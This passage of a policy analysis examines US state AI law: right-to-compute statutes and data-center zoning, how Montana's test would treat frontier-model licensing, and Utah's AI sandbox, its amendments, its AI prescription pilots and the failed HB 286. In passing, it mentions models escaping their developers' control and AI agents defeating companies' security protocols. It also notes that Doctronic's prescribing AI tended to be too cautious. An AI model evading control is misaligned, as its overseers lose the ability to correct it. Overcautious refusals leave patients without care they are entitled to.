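- A law like Colorado's 2024 AI Act imposes extra compliance duties on small businesses because they use software to do their work.

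Barkley and Chinault connect the home server to SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed. That bill required no license and applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. They acknowledge that it targeted the largest developers, but argue that it would have made lower thresholds easier to adopt later. This worry has some basis, because computing gets cheaper and a fixed threshold gradually covers smaller developers. SB 53 reduces the problem by adding a revenue test for its heavier duties.

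The Colorado example has a different weakness. The legislature itself passed that law, and only a constitutional amendment such as CACR 6 could reliably stop a legislature from passing a similar one.

The deeper disagreement is about whether punishment after the fact is enough. It works fairly well when the culprit can compensate the victims and the threat deters others, but badly for a disaster that kills thousands of people, since no company could make up for the loss. Governments therefore already require advance approval for new medicines and nuclear reactors. People who believe the most powerful AI models could cause comparable harm have good reason to want checks before release. The promoters' case is strongest for ordinary computing, where such harm is very unlikely.

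Promoters also point to the safeguards in these laws, but they have sometimes described Montana's inaccurately. In March 2025 Barkley praised a "human-in-the-loop" safeguard as a key feature of the Montana bill. The legislature then removed that safeguard, but the campaign announced in an April press release that the new law required a shutdown mechanism. Barkley and Chinault still cite Montana as a state that pairs the right to compute with human oversight requirements.

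### Local control of data centers

Critics say these bills strip communities of control over data centers. The local governments that deal with a data center's noise, water use and demand for land lose the most power, because they cannot change a state law. Even the threat of a lawsuit may discourage a small county from acting, as it may have done in Yellowstone.

Ammon compares the right to compute with free speech. Computers are built from logic gates, simple circuits that combine signals, and he argues that the government should need a compelling reason to forbid any combination of them, just as it does to forbid a combination of letters. The comparison is reasonable for software but much weaker for buildings. The First Amendment strongly protects what a newspaper prints, but the newspaper's printing plant must ordinarily obey the same zoning rules as other factories. Montana's Act may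 give a data center more protection from zoning than the First Amendment gives a printing plant.

The promoters reply that communities keep the powers they need. The James Madison Institute (2025) argues that regulators can still act under Montana's law, because the law lists compelling interests and only requires the government to show that a rule is necessary. ALEC's model lists preventing nuisances from data centers as a compelling interest. In 2026 ALEC also adopted a statement of principles that large data centers should pay the costs they impose on the electricity grid, so that other customers do not have to.

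This reply is convincing on noise and fairly convincing on electricity bills. Charging a data center for the grid upgrades it needs does not obviously restrict anyone's use of a computer, and neither Montana's Act nor the model law lists fees among the government actions it covers. The reply is less convincing when a community wants to limit water use, preserve farmland or pause construction while it studies the effects. ALEC's principles reject bans and moratoria outright, so critics and promoters agree that the aim is to prevent them but disagree about whether that aim is good.

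States that want to limit local control can also do so directly. In May 2026, a New Hampshire Senate bill to strengthen towns' power over data centers drew an amendment that would have done the opposite, barring rules specific to data centers and allowing the centers automatically in commercial and industrial zones, according to News From The States. Such a proposal gives towns and companies a clearer rule than a right to compute, whose effect on zoning depends on how courts apply the test. It also makes the loss of local power plain to voters.

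### How Montana's test would treat a frontier developer

Suppose a Montana agency adopted three rules for any company training a model above California's computing threshold. The company would have to publish a safety plan, obtain a license before training, and not release any model the agency finds dangerous. The example uses an agency because the legislature could override the Act with a new statute. No court has applied Montana's test to rules like these, so the following is analysis, not settled law.

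The duty to publish a safety plan would probably survive. Because the company could still train and release its models, a court might decide that the duty does not restrict computing. The company could reply that the Montana Legislature defined "government actions" to include any "condition" that restricts the use of computers, and that forced publication burdens free expression. Even if the court applied the full test, the agency would have a good case. Preventing mass deaths is a compelling interest, and when judges strike down a harsher rule, the milder alternative they suggest is often disclosure.

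The two approaches conflict most sharply over the license. The Act's definition expressly includes permits, and a company without a license could not use its own computers for the training it had planned. The agency would have to show that milder measures, such as published plans, outside testing and a check before release, would not be enough. It could argue that some dangers arise before release, because thieves may steal a model or the model may escape its developer's control. California's executive order of September 2026 supports this argument by citing AI agents that defeated companies' security protocols.

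Still, a license based only on computing power would also delay training that posed no unusual danger, and would probably fail for that reason. The agency would have a better chance if it required a license only when tests of a company's earlier models had revealed specific dangerous abilities, and if it had to decide each application by a deadline, using published criteria.

The ban on release is severe, but the agency might find it easier to defend than the license because it would be acting on evidence about a particular model. For example, tests might show that a model gives expert-level help with biological weapons and that anyone who downloads it can easily remove its safeguards. Nobody can recall a model once people have copied it, so later penalties would not undo the release. A court would still ask whether a narrower ban would work, such as forbidding downloads while letting the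 company offer the model through its own monitored servers. The rule would be much harder to defend if the agency could ban any model it considered too risky, without defined tests.

The agency might also argue that the Act protects computing only for "lawful purposes" and that the ban makes release unlawful. A court would probably reject this argument, because any new prohibition could then override the right that is supposed to limit it.

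SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act mainly require publication and reporting, so a state could probably adopt similar duties alongside a right to compute. Mandatory safety standards of the kind California is now considering would be harder to reconcile with that right. Their survival would depend on whether the state could link each standard to a specific danger and show that disclosure alone had not controlled it.

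## Utah's AI Policy Act and its 2025 amendments

Utah keeps its existing rules and lets a state office relax specific ones for individual companies, rather than establishing a right to compute. The office operates under the AI Policy Act (*S.B. 149 Artificial Intelligence Amendments*), which Governor Spencer Cox signed on March 13, 2024.

Under the Act, a business that breaks a consumer protection law cannot defend itself by arguing that generative AI made the false statement. Anyone using generative AI in dealings covered by those laws had to tell customers who asked that they were not talking to a human. People in occupations licensed through the state's Department of Commerce had to disclose this without being asked, at the start of the conversation. The fine was up to $2,500 per violation.

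The rest of the Act created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and its "learning laboratory", a research programme that includes Utah's regulatory sandbox. The Office chooses topics to study, consults agencies, companies and universities, and reports to a legislative committee each year with any laws it recommends. MultiState's *Utah's Measured Approach to Mental Health AI* describes how the Office's early work on mental health led to a pilot with a chatbot company and then to a 2025 statute.

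The legislature set the Office and the laboratory to expire on May 1, 2025, a year after the Act took effect. The disclosure duties had no expiry date because they were in a different chapter of the state code.

### How a company obtains relief

A company begins by telling the Office what its product does, who would use it and which Utah rule stands in its way, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Under the Act, it must then show that:

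- it has the expertise to develop and run the product responsibly
- it has enough money to meet its obligations during the test
- the product offers potentially substantial benefits to consumers that may outweigh the risks of relaxed enforcement
- it has an effective plan to monitor and minimize those risks
- the test's scale, scope and length are suitably limited

The benefit test is easy to pass because it requires only potential benefits that "may" outweigh the risks. To grant relief, the Office also needs the signature of the head of the agency that enforces the rule. For medical products, the Office consults outside clinicians and a working group of the state's Medical Licensing Board, and most applicants revise their proposals several times.

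The resulting contract is a regulatory mitigation agreement. Under the 2024 Act, it could set when a company must compensate users, allow time to fix a violation before any penalty, reduce fines and include other tailored terms. Utah Legislature's *H.B. 320 Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026), in force since May 6, 2026, makes clearer that an agreement can permit a use of AI despite a law that might impede it. The bill also created "joint interpretation agreements", which clarify how a law applies to an AI product. A company must still obey every law that its agreement does not waive or modify.

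Each agreement must state the limits on the product's use, the safeguards and the regulatory relief. Under HB 320, it must also state any required consumer disclosures and reporting for audits, which the Office must now conduct regularly. But the bill repealed a section that required every participant to report consumer harm and privacy breaches immediately, so that duty now depends on each agreement. The Office says companies running pilots in which AI starts a treatment must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours and return to full physician review.

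An agreement initially lasts at most 12 months. The 2024 Act allowed one 12-month extension and HB 320 allows two, so a test can now run for up to three years. The Office can end an agreement at any time and for any reason. A company that breaks the law or the agreement can be removed from the program immediately and face the ordinary penalties.

Texas included a sandbox in its 2025 AI law, the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA). Companies there can test for up to 36 months without an extension, while a Utah company needs two extensions to test for that long. The Texas attorney general cannot pursue a participant for breaking a rule that the state has waived. The state cannot waive TRAIGA's own bans, such as the one on AI designed to encourage self-harm. Utah's Act does not list any laws that cannot be waived, so the Office and the agencies decide. Arizona and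 Delaware also have sandboxes, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. Senator Ted Cruz has proposed a federal sandbox with waivers of up to ten years.

### What changed in 2025

The Utah Legislature's *S.B. 332 Artificial Intelligence Revisions* (2025) only moved the expiry date to July 1, 2027. SB 226 made the same change. Both bills would ordinarily have taken effect on May 7, 2025, six days after the Office was due to expire, so each let the extension take effect early if two-thirds of both houses approved it.

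The rest of the Utah Legislature's *S.B. 226 Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protection Amendments* (2025) rewrote the disclosure duties. A business must still disclose its use of AI to a customer who asks, but the request must now be "clear and unambiguous". Licensed professionals must volunteer this information only in a "high-risk" interaction. An interaction is high-risk if the AI collects sensitive data, such as health, financial or biometric data, or gives personalized advice that someone could reasonably rely on for a significant personal decision. The Division of Consumer Protection can add other uses by rule.

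SB 226 also created a safe harbor. The division cannot take action over a missing disclosure if the AI clearly states that it is AI, an AI assistant or not human, at the start of the interaction and throughout it.

Suppose a physical therapy clinic has a chatbot that explains standard exercises to patients. Under the 2024 Act, the clinic had to disclose the AI before the chat began if the explanations counted as part of its licensed services. Since May 2025, it no longer has to do so if the chatbot collects no health data and gives only general information. The clinic must still disclose the AI when a patient clearly asks, for example by typing "Am I talking to a person?", though a joke like "Do you ever sleep?" probably doesn't trigger the duty. If the chatbot asks where a patient hurts and adjusts the exercises to the answers, the interaction becomes high-risk and the clinic must again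 disclose the AI at the start. The simplest option is to keep an AI label on the screen throughout the chat, which qualifies the clinic for the safe harbor.

The Office describes SB 226 as extending the 2024 Act to consumer transactions. *Utah scales back reach of generative AI consumer protection law*, by the law firm Davis Polk, takes the opposite view, and the bill's text mostly supports the firm. The 2024 duty already covered consumer sales because it applied to every statute the division enforces. One change does favor consumers, since a violation now also counts as a deceptive practice under the state's consumer sales law.

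Utah Legislature's *H.B. 452 Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025) added duties for companies whose chatbots hold conversations like those between a patient and a therapist, if the company presents the chatbot as therapy or a reasonable person would believe it can provide therapy. The company may not sell or share what users type, and it may share their health information only in limited cases, such as when a health care provider requests it with the user's consent. The chatbot must label advertisements, and the company may not use a conversation to choose or tailor them. The chatbot must disclose that it is AI before first use, after seven days without use, and whenever a user asks.

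The bill also gives these companies a defense if the state accuses them of unlawful or unprofessional conduct under its licensing laws, for example by practicing therapy without a license. To use it, a company must have filed a written safety policy with the state and followed it. The policy must describe how licensed therapists help develop the chatbot, how the chatbot responds to an acute risk of physical harm, and how the company puts users' mental health ahead of engagement and profit. It must also describe testing, before release and regularly afterward, to ensure that the chatbot poses no greater risk than therapy with a licensed human. The standard is demanding, but the company writes the policy itself, and the bill does not require the state to approve it.

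| | What it loosens | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SB 332 | Keeps the sandbox open until July 2027 | Nothing |
| SB 226 | Fewer disclosures by licensed professionals, a stricter test for customers' questions, a safe harbor | Violations also count as deceptive practices |
| HB 452 | A defense against licensing charges | Limits on data sharing and advertising, repeated disclosures |

It is fair to call SB 226 and the sandbox deregulatory, but not the 2025 session as a whole. Utah reduced the duties of most businesses that use chatbots but imposed new ones on companies that sell mental health chatbots.

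### The pilots

The Office signed its first agreement on December 2, 2024, with ElizaChat, whose app schools can offer teenagers to support their mental wellness, according to TechBuzz News (2024). ElizaChat could break the law if its app provided therapy, which requires a license. The agreement gives the company 30 days to correct the problem if that happens and requires it to refer severe cases to trusted adults, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence regulatory mitigation agreement with ElizaChat* (2024). A second agreement, with Dentacor, covered AI that helps diagnose certain dental conditions, National Law Review reported.

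The pilot that drew the most attention began in October 2025 with Doctronic, a company whose AI renews prescriptions for chronic conditions. The Utah Department of Commerce announced it the following January in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). The AI cannot start a new drug, change a treatment or handle controlled substances. In the first phase, a physician approves every renewal before it reaches a pharmacy. In the second, a physician reviews each renewal soon afterward, and in the third, physicians check only a random sample.

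On April 20, 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Medical Licensing Board signed a letter urging the state to suspend the pilot immediately because they feared the AI would authorize refills without the necessary clinical oversight. The state refused the next day. Its reply, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026), argued that the pilot was already safe because a physician was still reviewing every renewal, and pointed out that the board's role is advisory. Physician review was a good reason not to stop the first phase, but the board's objection applies most strongly to the third. For that phase, the state could promise only that the AI would first have to prove safe in the earlier ones. In July the board still wanted the pilot halted, according to *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026).

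Supporters argue that delay also harms patients. The Utah Department of Commerce makes this case for a similar pilot with Legion Health, which renews psychiatric medication. The department says most Utah counties have a shortage of mental health providers, which leaves up to 500,000 residents without adequate care.

Early results are encouraging but limited. The Office reported in *Healthcare AI*, a State of Utah slide deck for the medical board, that clinicians agreed with Doctronic's AI as often as they agreed with each other. The AI tended to be too cautious, and most disagreements posed only mild risk. The slides give no case counts or error rates, and agreement between reviewers does not measure patient outcomes.

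The Office has since tightened the terms. It removed two drugs from Doctronic's list: butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills, and flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms. Originally the pilot could advance after 250 prescriptions in total, but now each group of medications must reach 250 separately, so easy renewals no longer count toward the threshold for riskier drugs. Even so, 250 is a small number for detecting rare harm. If the AI made a dangerous mistake once in every 500 renewals, a group of 250 would contain no such mistake about 61% of the time.

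Federal law is another uncertainty. State and federal laws technically do not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but the Food and Drug Administration has signaled it does not plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Utah can waive only its own requirements, so the pilots would be vulnerable if the agency decided to intervene.

In October 2026 Utah went further and let an AI issue new prescriptions. Nolla Health's service treats mild acne in adults, from $4.99 a month. Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterward up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. The Office describes different safeguards. It requires two physicians to approve each prescription in the first stage, and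 at least 95% agreement between physicians and the AI before the second. In the last stage it requires monthly audits of at least 10% of cases, which could let a fault go unnoticed for longer than weekly checks would.

The choice of acne as the condition limits the danger. The AI can prescribe only creams and other treatments applied to the skin, and it must turn away or refer patients who are pregnant or have severe acne. It cannot prescribe isotretinoin, an acne pill that can cause serious birth defects.

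The Office says patients keep all their usual legal remedies, including malpractice claims, if something goes wrong. The remedies clause in the contract, Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), is more limited. It preserves claims by people who are "physically harmed", under laws that the agreement does not waive. The agreement runs for 12 months from the service's launch, which takes it past July 1, 2027, when the statute behind it is due to expire, so the legislature will have to decide the sandbox's future before the pilot has run its full term.

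### The frontier bill of 2026

In 2026 Utah came close to adopting its own frontier safety law. The Utah Legislature's *H.B. 286 Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), sponsored by Republican Representative Doug Fiefia, used almost the same computing and revenue thresholds as California's SB 53. It would have placed similar duties on large developers, including publishing a safety plan and reporting safety incidents within 15 days. It would also have protected whistleblowers, and its maximum penalties matched those in New York's amended RAISE Act.

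The bill went further than California's law in protecting children. It would also have required a large developer to publish a child protection plan if its chatbot had at least a million monthly users and was likely to attract minors. In the House, Fiefia described a teenager named Adam who, he said, had used a chatbot to learn how to end his life.

A House committee approved the bill 8 to 0 on January 27. On February 12, the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs sent the Senate majority leader a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), which called the bill "unfixable" and contrary to the administration's AI agenda but gave no legal argument. Officials had already spent two weeks urging Fiefia to drop the bill and had offered no changes that would satisfy them, according to a source quoted in Axios' *White House pressures Utah lawmaker to kill AI transparency bill*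 (2026).

House Majority Leader Casey Snider moved to "circle" the bill, which sets it aside on the floor, and the House never held a final vote. UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026) places the memo just days before that motion, but the timeline in PRIA's *Utah H.B. 286* (2026) dates the circling to February 5, a week before the memo. If that date is right, the memo cannot have caused the delay, though the private pressure may have. House Speaker Mike Schultz said he could understand some of the administration's concerns about states legislating on national security, according to Cabrera's *As White House blocks Utah AI bill* (2026). ParentsRISE!, a group that campaigns for online safety, called the bill "the bare minimum" and objected that the White House had not engaged with its contents.

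HB 286 died when the session ended on March 6. Fiefia's narrower bill on companion chatbots, HB 438, passed the House 68 to 1 but fell three votes short in the Senate, according to KSL's *Utah built a shield against AI harm*. He said he would keep working with industry to refine HB 286 before the next session.
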